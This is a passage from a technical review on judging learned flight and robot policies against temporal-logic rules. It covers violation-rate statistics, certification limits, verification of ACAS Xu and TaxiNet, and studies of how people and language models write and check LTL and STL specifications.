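| Beirami and Islam, F-16 throttle | Airspeed within 2% of the target for the last 5 seconds | 20 | 40% | No |
| Beirami and Islam, same test | Same | 20 | 5% | Conformal shield |

None of these studies measured a violation rate on a real aircraft. So and colleagues flew a real quadcopter but gave no success rate.

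### Why the rows are hard to compare

Meng and colleagues' flights last 10 seconds, and Beirami and Islam's last a minute. A policy that broke a rule on 1% of 10-second flights would, at the same rate per second, break it on 26% of five-minute flights.

The rules also differ in difficulty. In the test with 990 flights, a policy that never received the formulas still satisfied half of them. In the F-16 tests, the rule and the disturbances changed together, so the results can't show how much of the rise from 0% to 40% came from each.

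A violation rate also gives every failure the same weight. Zeitler and colleagues' SAC policy failed every flight by keeping both aircraft away from the target, which is useless but poses no collision risk. Average robustness doesn't solve this problem. In the hardest F-16 scenario, the two shields had the same average robustness, 0.017, although one allowed five violations in 20 flights and the other allowed one.

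Finally, Meng and colleagues averaged over seven training runs, while Zeitler and colleagues reported the best policy from each method, which tends to make their violation rates too low.

### What a number of clean flights shows

The sampling formula from the previous section, `1 − (1 − ε)^N`, can also bound the true violation rate. If N independent flights produce no violations, setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for ε gives a 95% upper confidence bound, which is close to 3/N for large N.

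| Flights without a violation | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The F-16 policy had no violations in 20 flights under normal conditions, but at 95% confidence its true violation rate could still be as high as one in seven. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 flights without a violation, and one violation in those 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. A bound of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a violation. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or almost three years of continuous flying. If the developer then retrains the policy, the count starts again, because the old flights are evidence about a different policy.

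Three hundred flights over one ridge on one calm day also say little about other ridges or about wind.

Showing that a system falls well short of a requirement takes far fewer runs. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, includes a test of TaxiNet, an experimental network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position on the runway from a wing-mounted camera. A simple controller then steers the aircraft. In the test, which added random noise to the camera images, the simulated aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and had to be within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. After 381 simulator runs, which took two hours, the test found that the aircraft could not meet this requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, 381 independent runs are enough to put an estimated rate within 10 percentage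 points of the true one with 99.9% confidence.

### Many rules at once

Pilots have to follow many rules on every flight. A policy that follows each of 20 independent rules on 99% of flights follows all 20 on only about 82% of flights (0.99²⁰). To follow all 20 on 99% of flights, it could break each rule on no more than about one flight in 2,000.

Violations of different rules are rarely independent. An aircraft that drifts off course may enter a prohibited area and miss its deadline on the same flight. If a policy breaks each of 20 rules on 1% of flights, it keeps all 20 on 99% of flights if the violations always occur together and on 80% if they never do. A developer therefore can't work out the overall rate from the rate for each rule and has to count the flights on which the policy kept every rule.

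### What aircraft certification asks for

Certification rules for large aeroplanes set much stricter limits. In the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and it allows higher probabilities for less serious failures. The last column applies the calculation above to hours instead of flights.

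| Consequence of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators running 100 times faster than real time could cover that in 3.4 years, but the result would hold only for the simulated aircraft and weather.

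Manufacturers prove such figures from the measured failure rates of individual parts rather than by flying, and they add enough independent backups that several parts would have to fail at once. For software, certification relies on a strict development process instead of a failure probability. A neural network fits neither approach well. Two copies of the same network can't back each other up, because they make the same mistake on the same input, and an engineer can't trace each of a network's thousands or millions of weights to a written requirement.

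The comparison with the first table is rough. Missing a 2% airspeed band is not catastrophic, and the 5% and 40% figures come from a deliberately harsh scenario. Section 25.1309 applies to transport aeroplanes, while small drones and military aircraft come under other rules. An altitude floor over a ridge is a closer match, because breaking it can mean hitting the ground. The simulated tests in the first table are much too small to establish a rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

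### Nine controllers out of 5,000

*Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) is an early large-scale attempt to judge learned flight controllers by temporal logic. The team trained networks to make a simulated 28-gram quadcopter follow commanded rates of roll, pitch and yaw. The reward depended only on the difference between the actual and commanded rates. They applied temporal logic afterwards, using programs called STL observers to evaluate formulas on recorded flights.

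Whenever the commanded rate changed and then stayed steady for half a second, the observers checked three things:

- The aircraft came within 5% of the new rate within the half-second.
- It did not overshoot by more than 10% of the change during the first quarter of a second.
- It stayed within 5% of the change during the next quarter of a second.

In the main experiment, Bernini and colleagues trained a controller for each combination of four training algorithms, 20 network sizes and three sets of inputs. They saved each controller at 30 points during training and tested each saved version on 100 flights of 20 seconds, which makes 720,000 flights. In total, they compared more than 16,000 parameter choices.

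The team found that only 9 of about 5,000 controllers complied with the specifications. Compliance can't have meant passing every check, because even the best controllers failed some. The next table compares a network trained with SAC to a PID controller that the team tuned for a fast response. A PID controller is a conventional controller that corrects according to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

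| Controller and conditions | Reached the rate in time | No large overshoot | Stayed close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, normal | 97.4% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| PID, normal | 70.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Network, one motor down to 80% power | 94.2% | 92.9% | 81.6% |
| PID, one motor down to 80% power | 58.2% | 94.0% | 2.9% |
| Network, gusts up to 10 metres a second | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

The network did much better overall, though the PID controller's 0.5% makes it look worse than it is. The controller took about 0.4 seconds on average to reach a new rate, so it almost always failed a check that began after 0.25 seconds. A longer time limit would have narrowed the gap.

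The percentages are also per commanded rate, not per flight. A 20-second flight can contain about 30 commanded rates. If overshoots were independent, a controller that avoided them on 96.6% of commanded rates would complete only about 35% of such flights without one.

### Proving a property instead of sampling

Test flights can cover only some of the possible situations, so researchers have also tried to prove properties of networks for every input in a range. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the other aircraft's position, heading and speed, its own aircraft's speed, and its previous advice. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second, or not to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. A later proposal replaced the table with 45 small neural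 networks that take up about a thousandth of the space.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can check whether these networks score the instructions correctly over whole regions of inputs. For example, it can check whether the network commands a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. As a temporal formula, this property is `G (ahead → turn)`, and one can check it one decision at a time.

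The system is meant to satisfy a different formula, `G ¬collision`, which depends on how decisions follow one another. A network that alternated between commanding left and right turns every second would satisfy the first formula at every step while the aircraft flew almost straight towards the other aircraft. Proving that the second formula holds requires a model of how the aircraft moves.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out that kind of check. They worked backwards from every state in which the two aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other:

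1. For each possible instruction, compute the states one second earlier that could have led there.
2. Discard the states in which the network would have given a different instruction.
3. Repeat until no states remain, which proves safety, or until the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, where an encounter begins.

To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded each state to a grid before running the network. When the proof failed, they made the grid finer, and eventually found encounters in which the original network, without rounding, also led to a collision. This happened even though their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each instruction at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. With tighter limits on the speed of the system's own aircraft, they proved the rounded version safe.

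These networks came from an early prototype, so the result is not evidence about any system in service. Bak and Tran show that collisions are possible, but not how often they would happen.

Bak and Tran's proofs also have a gap, because they check for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet a second, the highest speed in the model, cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. A collision could therefore happen between checks and go undetected, although the collisions Bak and Tran found are real within the model. They note that the method can be extended to continuous time.

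An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), verified two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, with the aircraft's motion included. Proofs over whole encounters are therefore possible for small networks with few inputs. Bak and Tran's approach depends on having few inputs, so it cannot be applied to a policy that flies from camera images.

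When engineers can't prove that a policy meets its specification, they can search for violations instead, which is called falsification. A falsification tool uses the results of earlier tests to choose each new one and concentrates on conditions that bring the system close to breaking its rule. Manganaris and colleagues note in their survey that falsification finds bugs effectively but gives weaker guarantees than verification. Because the tool seeks out these conditions, the share of tests that end in violations does not measure how often the policy would break its rule in normal operations.

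### Completing the task while breaking the rules

Many tests of learned policies record only whether the policy completed its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rule violations such tests miss, using robot arms instead of aircraft. It added STL rules to existing simulated tasks and applied them to runs by 24 vision-language-action policies, the type Logic-VLA uses. For example, the rules limit contact force to 200 newtons, the movement of objects that aren't part of the task to 5 millimetres, and the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees.

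Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one rule on 18% to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, each policy broke a rule on 38% to 56% of its successful runs. Policies that were better at the kitchen tasks didn't follow the rules more often. In one group of five policies, task success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of runs with no violations stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

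The results cover capable policies that were never trained on the rules, so they don't show how a policy trained on a specification would behave. The violation rates also depend on the limits, and the 5-millimetre limit is strict. But when Fan and colleagues varied the limits from half to two and a half times their original values, the ranking of the policies changed little.

Some violations may be unavoidable if the policy is to complete the task. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. This suggests that the task may require something the rule forbids, though Fan and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove this.

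Violations also varied in duration. On the tabletop tasks, excessive force typically lasted a single control step, while a moved or tilted object usually stayed that way for dozens of steps. The equivalent in flight would be a momentary dip below an altitude floor and a long stretch beneath it, which count equally in a violation rate.

Fan and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, and 4 of its 26 successful runs broke a rule. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

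### Unfamiliar conditions

Learned policies tend to break more rules when conditions differ from those in training. For example, when one motor lost power, Bernini and colleagues' network stayed close to the commanded rate 81.6% of the time, down from 99.5%. Training with motor failures didn't help, as a network trained that way scored 79.0% on the same test.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of 66 simulated safety scenarios for robot policies, reports that changes to the scene or the camera images reduced safety far more than changes to the wording of the instruction. If the same holds for aircraft, testing a policy in haze, at dusk or over unfamiliar terrain will reveal more than testing it on many phrasings of a directive. The paper also reports that weaker policies failed more dangerously.

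### Misread propositions

A policy can also break a rule because it misjudges the aircraft's position. The clearest evidence comes from *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), which tested TaxiNet. Only TaxiNet's perception is learned, and a hand-written controller does the steering, so the two could be tested separately.

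Boeing, which developed TaxiNet, required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline. Because the simulated aircraft could start up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave it 10 seconds to get there:

`F[0, 10 s] G (e ≤ 1.5)`

where e is the distance from the centreline in metres. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, with random starting positions, weather and times of day between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The aircraft violated the specification on 44.8% of runs and left the runway entirely on 9.1%.

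Fremont and colleagues then looked for patterns in the failures. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, and the researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera's view shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic performance disappeared.

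They also replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and repeated the failed runs. Every run then satisfied the specification, so all of the failures came from errors in the network's position estimates from the images.

Retraining on more varied images, without increasing their number, helped a great deal:

| Version | Violated the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
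| Original | 44.8% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 18% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 17% | 0.6% |

The two retrained versions violated the specification about equally often, but one left the runway more than six times as often as the other. Even the better version failed at the runway crossing.

The simulator had access to the aircraft's true position, so it recorded every violation correctly. A monitor on a real aircraft that relied on the same camera and network could report compliance while the aircraft rolled off the centreline.

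### Rewards that leave out the rule

Some violations happen because nothing in training discouraged them. Zeitler and colleagues, for example, found that their PPO policy rarely met its target requirement until they added a penalty for missing it. Discounting can also lead to violations by making a fast, risky route score higher than a slow, safe one.

Fan and colleagues tested whether adding the missing information would help. They took a policy that already completed 99.5% of a group of tabletop tasks and collected pairs of successful runs, one that kept the rules and one that didn't. They then trained the policy to prefer the run that kept the rules. The share of runs that kept every rule rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell by less than a percentage point. Rewarding task success alone could not have taught the policy this preference, because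 both runs in each pair had succeeded.

Violations can have causes other than the reward. Bernini and colleagues' controllers overshot in short spikes, and their reward contained no explicit limit on overshoot. But the team found that the networks let an error on one axis affect the command on another. A controller trained only on roll, where this could not happen, had no spikes. The team still expects that a reward based on the STL formulas would make the spikes smaller.

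### Rules that a flight never tests

A low violation rate can also mislead, because a flight may satisfy a formula without ever facing the situation it covers. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. For example, a flight with no alerts satisfies the earlier rule about low-altitude alerts, `G (alert → F[0, 30 s] (h ≥ 3000))`, however badly the policy would have responded to one.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 test flights, an alert sounds on 40 of them, and the policy responds too late on 10. The violation rate is 1% of all flights but 25% of the flights on which the rule applied. Flights without an alert also don't help bound the failure rate after an alert. If 300 flights pass without a violation but only 12 included an alert, the true failure rate after an alert could still be as high as 22%.

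The formulas in Bernini and colleagues' quadcopter study apply only when the commanded rate stays steady for half a second. They would almost never apply to the most demanding flights, a "hard" class in which the command changes every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The study's percentages count only steady commands, which excludes trivial passes but also means the percentages don't cover fast-changing commands.

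Fan and colleagues list the rules that apply to each task, so that a rule doesn't count against a policy that has to break it. The limit on tilting an object, for example, doesn't apply when the task is to put a bottle in a wine rack. But if a task combines carrying a bottle with racking it, the limit is off for the whole run, including the part where the bottle should stay upright.

Switching a rule off for only part of a run requires a more precise formula, such as one that lifts the limit once the bottle reaches the rack. The directive's altitude floor already has this form because it ends at the ridge. For rules triggered by an event, such as an alert, a test report could give both the number of flights on which the event occurred and the number that broke the rule.

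## Could pilots write these specifications?

The violation rates in the previous section are useful only if the formula matches what the pilot or commander wanted, because a policy can satisfy the wrong formula on every flight. There appears to be no published experiment in which pilots wrote temporal-logic formulas. The best evidence on human error comes from students and researchers, who made many mistakes on sentences much simpler than a flight directive.

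### Mistakes by people who had studied LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk on robot planning and the audience didn't notice. They gave people short English sentences to translate into LTL formulas. The sentences described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light or, in the last round, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

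| Who took part | Formulas written | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 285 | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 58 | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022, who explained their reasoning aloud | 55 | 47% |

The students were taking an advanced logic course that included about four lectures on LTL, a lab session and two assignments. The researchers had all encountered LTL before, and most worked in formal methods.

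These rates probably overstate how often the same people would make mistakes on ordinary sentences, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had exposed misconceptions in an earlier round with 90 students. Some of the answers marked wrong were also correct on a reading the question writers hadn't intended. "Blue will turn on", for example, could mean that the light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on. Without the 18 answers of this kind, the 2021 students' error rate would be about 41%. The researchers' rate comes from only 58 answers, so the true figure could be between about 18% and 40%.

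The next table counts the main mistakes in each group. An answer could contain more than one. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mistake | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 | A similar mistake in flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing or added | 47 | 7 | 10 | `¬inR` for "never enter area R" |
| Unstated assumption | 30 | 4 | 8 | `F (call ∧ X G ¬call)` for "call exactly once" |
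| Operator misused or added | 22 | 1 | 2 | `(G high) U past` for the altitude floor |
| Condition at the wrong step | 11 | 3 | 3 | `alert → climb` for "climb at the step after an alert" |

Without "always", `¬inR` applies only to the first moment, so any flight that starts outside area R satisfies it. The single-call formula requires a last call but allows any number of calls before it. The altitude-floor formula requires an aircraft that starts before the ridge to stay at or above 3,000 feet for the rest of the flight, even beyond the ridge.

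Someone would soon notice the mistake in the altitude floor, because the first good flight that descended beyond the ridge would fail. A missing "always" is more dangerous because it makes the rule too easy to satisfy. A policy that flew through area R on every flight would have a violation rate of 0% under `¬inR`.

The more clauses a directive has, the more likely its author is to get at least one wrong. If each of the running directive's three clauses had a 28% chance of error, independently of the others, all three would be right only 37% of the time. With a 47% chance of error per clause, all three would be right only 15% of the time. The same people did better at explaining a given formula in English, getting 15% to 24% of answers wrong.

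### Patterns and restricted English

Replacing the symbols with English words isn't enough. The students in the table already wrote `always`, `eventually` and `until` in place of G, F and U. In 2021 the notation also used `after` for "at the next step", and Greenman and colleagues found that the word's everyday meaning misled people. The researchers renamed it `next_state` for the 2022 round, and their data suggest this helped.

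With a pattern library, the author has less to write, choosing a ready-made formula with blanks and filling in the propositions, as with the five patterns that Luvini and colleagues used for controller rules. An author who chooses the invariant pattern for area R can't forget the "always", because the pattern already includes it. The author still has to choose the right pattern.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) has users fill in blanks in an English sentence to state when a requirement applies, which component it covers, what that component must do and how soon. The software then generates the temporal-logic formula. NASA developed FRET for engineers who write system requirements, and they have more time to choose their words than a commander speaking over the radio.

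Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, use a similar set of templates for spacecraft software. One of them is "The component shall maintain state unless condition". The altitude floor would fit it as "The aircraft shall maintain `high` unless `past`", which has two plausible translations:

- `high W past`, under which the floor ends for good at the first crossing;
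- `G (high ∨ past)`, under which the floor applies again whenever the aircraft is back on the near side.

An aircraft that crosses the ridge, turns back and descends to 2,500 feet satisfies only the first. The template always gives every user the same formula, which is an advantage over free text, but users have to learn which formula that is.

Timing words cause the same difficulty. One requirement in the study is that if a satellite in inertial navigation mode loses its positioning signal for more than 12.8 seconds, it must switch to its star tracker immediately. The tool translates this as

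`G ((inertial ∧ lost ∧ timer > 12.8) → startracker)`

Here "immediately" means in the same entry of the trace, so a program that detected the loss in one cycle and switched in the next would violate the formula. That may be right for this software, but a pilot told to turn immediately needs a few seconds to respond and would always violate such a formula.

The study's evidence for templates is that GPT-4o translated 67 of 76 requirements correctly when it first had to rewrite them in template form, and 41 when it didn't. People might benefit as much, but the study didn't test whether the templates reduce mistakes by engineers or operators.

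### Planners that write the formula

Another way to help is to hide the formula entirely. A 2019 version of Fly-by-Logic, the drone-fleet planner mentioned earlier, has a graphical interface where the operator lays out a mission's regions and time limits. The software then translates the mission into STL and computes the trajectories. In 2013, researchers at Linköping University in Sweden published a mission language for uncrewed aircraft, based on a temporal logic. It describes a mission as a tree of tasks, which one participant can delegate to another.

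Drawing on a map removes some of the difficulties people have when writing formulas by hand. When an operator draws area R, the drawing supplies the coordinates and the software adds the "always". The drawing doesn't specify when a five-minute limit starts or whether R has a ceiling, so the interface has to prompt for these. Operators can also express only the rules that the interface has controls for. The altitude floor needs a control that ends one rule when the aircraft reaches a place, and a rule about radio calls needs something other than a map.

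Both projects show that software can turn an operator's plan into temporal logic. Neither appears to have measured how often operators got the mission they intended. That would require giving operators written missions and comparing the results with reference formulas, as Greenman and colleagues did.

### Translation by language models

A language model lets the author write a specification in ordinary English. Ma, Liang and colleagues took their test requirements from 38 pages of documents for software that points a satellite at the sun. A panel of aerospace and formal-methods experts wrote the reference formulas. LTL could express 76 of the 79 requirements, and the other three were general summaries with nothing to check.

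Their tool, AeroReq2LTL, first extracts each requirement from the document, together with the tables that define the software's signals. A language model then rewrites the requirement in template form, using a dictionary that links engineering phrases to signals. Finally, fixed rules turn the template into a formula without a language model. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Method | Correct, out of 76 |
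|---|---|
| Full tool | 67 |
| Without the dictionary | 53 |
| Without the templates | 41 |
| nl2spec, an earlier tool that builds the formula in stages | 46 |
| Direct request to GPT-4o | 27 |

GPT-4o had also done badly on aerospace requirements in the earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The full tool more than doubled GPT-4o's success rate here but still got nine requirements wrong. It also produced a formula for each of the three summaries, although no formula would have been right.

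The improvement depended on a dictionary that Ma and colleagues built from eight earlier software packages for the same satellite system and that aerospace engineers corrected by hand. A flying unit would need a similar dictionary for its call signs, waypoints and airspace, and would have to update it whenever these changed. Spacecraft operators may have sat on the expert panel but otherwise took no part, and all 76 requirements came from one piece of software.

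### Matching words to propositions

A formula can have the right structure and still refer to the wrong things. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores structure and grounding separately. The instruction "hold at H, then proceed to the tanker" has the structure `F (p₁ ∧ F p₂)`, which a translator can produce without knowing what p₁ and p₂ stand for. Grounding links p₁ to holding at H and p₂ to reaching the tanker. If the software links p₁ to the wrong holding point, the formula is still well formed.

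The benchmark has three scenarios: a warehouse robot, a search-and-rescue robot and a traffic-light controller. The software generated the sentences from 43 templates and varied the names. For example, the warehouse sentences may refer to a bench as a "long chair".

NL2TL, a small trained model, got every formula right in all three scenarios when English and colleagues gave it sentences with placeholders already in place of the names. NL2TL has no grounding step, so they added the best one they had, and the share of complete formulas that were correct fell to between 46% and 60%. For two other translators, the share was between 26% and 38%.

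The same team then built a grounding tool, described in *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025). It works from a list of everything the system can refer to. For an aircraft, the list might contain actions such as `hold(point)` and `enter(area)`, followed by the names of the points and areas. A small neural network first chooses the action. If that is `hold`, which needs a point, the network chooses only among the points, so it can't put area R where a holding point belongs.

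The table gives the share of complete formulas that were correct. Lang2LTL is an earlier tool that matches phrases to names by similarity of meaning.

| Scenario | NL2TL with added grounding | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 54.4% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Traffic lights | 60.1% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Warehouse | 46.2% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

All three tools got the structure right on at least 95% of sentences, so almost all of the difference comes from grounding.

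GinSign's results are impressive, but the tests are narrow. The largest list had four actions and 175 names, and the same team wrote the benchmark and the tool. When GinSign was trained on two scenarios and tested on naming objects in the third, its F1 score fell to about 65% when the third was the warehouse. The network chooses from a fixed list, so if range control opened a danger area that wasn't on it, the formula would have to refer to something else.

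GinSign also does not handle numbers or time limits, so it could match "area R" and "holding point H" but not "3,000 feet" or "within five minutes". None of the sentences in these tests came from an operator.

### Newer models and longer rules

More recent language models do much better on short sentences. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) first examined four collections of sentences used to test translators. In one, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. Other items were ambiguous, such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. The reference formula allows a visit to AP2 before AP1, although "first" suggests otherwise.

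They then compared their method with ordinary five-example prompting on two of the collections, with and without such ambiguous items.

| Collection | Ordinary prompting | NEUROSTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions, ambiguous items included | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Robot instructions, ambiguous items removed | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic sentences, ambiguous items included | 76.5% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic sentences, ambiguous items removed | 97.4% | 100% |

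On short, unambiguous sentences, the newer models make few mistakes, and NEUROSTAR improves their accuracy by a few points at most. It prompts two language models for two formulas each, converts the formulas into automata and searches for traces on which they disagree. For the altitude floor, if one candidate used until and another used weak until, the search would find a flight that stays high and never crosses the ridge. One of the two models then judges whether the English allows that flight, and both revise their formulas accordingly, without consulting the person who wrote the sentence.

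Real rules are harder to translate into formulas. Saha and colleagues applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. Before any revision, the candidate formulas had the same meaning for 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the robot instructions.

The researchers had no reference formulas for the law, so they checked each formula by generating one trace that it rejects and asking human reviewers whether the trace broke the law. For 89 of 106 formulas, most reviewers agreed that it did. This check can expose a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal.

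An example that Saha and colleagues present as a success has that second problem. The law requires drivers to pull over and stop when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and to stay there until it has passed. Slightly simplified, the generated formula is

`G ((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F (stopped ∧ ((stopped U released) ∨ G stopped)))`

where `released` is true when the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer is directing traffic. "Eventually" has no time limit. A driver who ignores the ambulance and stops at the roadside ten minutes later satisfies the formula, because by then `released` is true. An order to leave an area "as soon as practicable" could go wrong in the same way.

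Saha and colleagues identify missing propositions as the main limitation. A section on aggressive driving lists speeding, following too closely and other offences, but the formula was only "never drive aggressively", with a single proposition covering them all. A language model wrote the list of 352 propositions, which also lacked many distances, speeds and named places, details that a commander's directive depends on.

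### Translators that can decline

All of the tools above produce a formula even when they misinterpret the sentence. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that accepts a translator's formula only if its combined score on two checks is good enough, and otherwise rejects it. In the first check, one language model translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. In the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how often the formulas agree.

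Wang and colleagues set the threshold using instructions for which they already have correct formulas. The user chooses a risk budget, the largest acceptable share of instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. As with the conformal shield, the guarantee holds on average and only if new instructions resemble those used to set the threshold.

In the main test, GPT-5.2 translated with 20 worked examples and was wrong in about 48% of cases. With a risk budget of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. It accepted none of the LTL translations, because no threshold met the budget.

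The 10% applies to all instructions, not just the accepted ones. Out of 100 STL instructions, the system would accept about 35 and could be wrong on 10 of those, or up to 29%. That is better than 48%, but a commander who heard "10% risk" would probably expect nine out of ten accepted formulas to be right. Somebody would also have to rephrase the other 65 instructions or write their formulas by hand.

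Agreement between repeated translations was weak evidence of correctness, because 37.5% of the formulas were wrong even when the attempts agreed. This matters for any translator a pilot might use, since people may trust a tool that gives the same answer every time.

Part of the 48% comes from the test. The collection contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, and a model trained on the collection's conventions was wrong only about 2% of the time. Pilots have conventions too, and training a translator on them could help just as much. But someone who knows both flying and temporal logic would have to write the training examples, plus more examples to set the threshold. Wang and colleagues used 200 for each of three levels of complexity.

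The guarantee also weakened when the instructions changed. In one test, they set the threshold using formulas with at least four propositions and then applied it to formulas with three. Wrong formulas were accepted on 15.1% of instructions, above the 10% limit. A filter meant to detect unfamiliar instructions did not reduce this rate.

### Inferring the formula from example flights

Pilots could supply recorded flights instead of writing specifications. In the simplest version, an engineer writes a formula with a number left blank, such as c in `(h ≥ c) W past`, and software finds the value that best fits the recordings.

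Suppose 40 pilots fly the route well, and their lowest altitudes before the ridge range from 3,080 to 3,900 feet. The strictest floor that all 40 satisfy is 3,080 feet, although the commander said 3,000. If a forty-first pilot dips to 2,950 feet by mistake and nobody removes that flight, the inferred floor drops to 2,950. Flights that an instructor has marked as violations help, because the software can look for a value that separates them from the good flights. With a bad flight at 2,950 feet and the lowest good one at 3,080, any floor between them fits.

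More ambitious methods also search for the form of the formula, and they can find a regularity that nobody intended. If the wind was from the north on every recorded day and all 41 aircraft reached H from the south, "approach H from the south" fits the recordings as well as any real rule does. More varied flights would reduce the problem, but recordings cannot show how a pilot would have responded to an event that never occurred in them.

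The application closest to military flying is a 2019 system that scored large-force exercises, in which many aircraft fly a combat mission together, against objectives encoded in LTL. Its reported accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96 measures how well software can judge a mission once it has the objectives, not whether aircrew could have written them.

In 2025 Sakano and colleagues inferred the numerical parameters of STL formulas from the behaviour of a trained agent in a racing game. The same approach applied to a flight policy would describe what the policy already does, including its mistakes. If the policy usually crossed the ridge at 2,900 feet, the inferred floor would be about 2,900 feet, and the policy would appear to comply with it.

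## Could pilots check a specification before flying with it?

People and software both write wrong formulas, so someone has to inspect a specification before an aircraft flies by it. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that translates instructions into LTL and computes behaviour from the resulting formula. The paper explains that this behaviour is correct only relative to the formula, the objects the software matched to the formula's propositions, and the modelled actions, so a correct planner doesn't remove the need for inspection.

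Two experiments measured how well people carry out such inspections. Participants gave the right answer 45% of the time in one and 65% in the other. Most were members of the public, and neither experiment specifically recruited pilots.

### Judging one flight and judging a formula

Checking a specification can mean trace checking, where a person judges whether one flight satisfies a formula, or validation, where the person judges whether every flight the formula allows is acceptable. Approving a specification requires validation, because a policy that complies with it may fly any of the allowed flights.

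One bad flight is enough to reject a formula, but no number of good ones is enough to approve it. Take the full version of the running directive:

`φ = ((h ≥ 3000) W (x ≥ 0)) ∧ F[0, 300 s] (dH ≤ 1) ∧ G (dR > 0)`

An aircraft could cross the ridge, reach H at second 280 and then dive into the ground, and every clause would still hold. The commander could reasonably rely on other rules that already forbid flying into the ground, but whoever approves φ then has to know those rules and judge all of them together.

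A formula can also be too strict, for example when an "until" operator forbids an aircraft from turning back from a storm. To find this fault, a person has to look at the flights the formula rejects. The two experiments tested only the extreme case, a formula that no plan could satisfy.

### Sixty-two volunteers and a game of capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults could validate specifications. Most came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the researchers invited the rest from formal-methods research groups. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid, which the blue side won by bringing a flag home while avoiding stationary red agents.

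In each case, participants saw a starting map and an STL specification for blue's plans. They chose one of three answers:

- valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses.

In an invented example of what they had to look for, blue starts at home and the specification is `F[0, 20] atFlag ∧ F[0, 30] atHome`. A plan that fetches the flag and returns satisfies it, but so does a plan that goes to the flag and stays there, because blue was at home at step 0. The right answer is therefore that blue can lose.

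After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant answered 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They received $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, and the best scorer received a $25 bonus. The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English text, and a decision tree.

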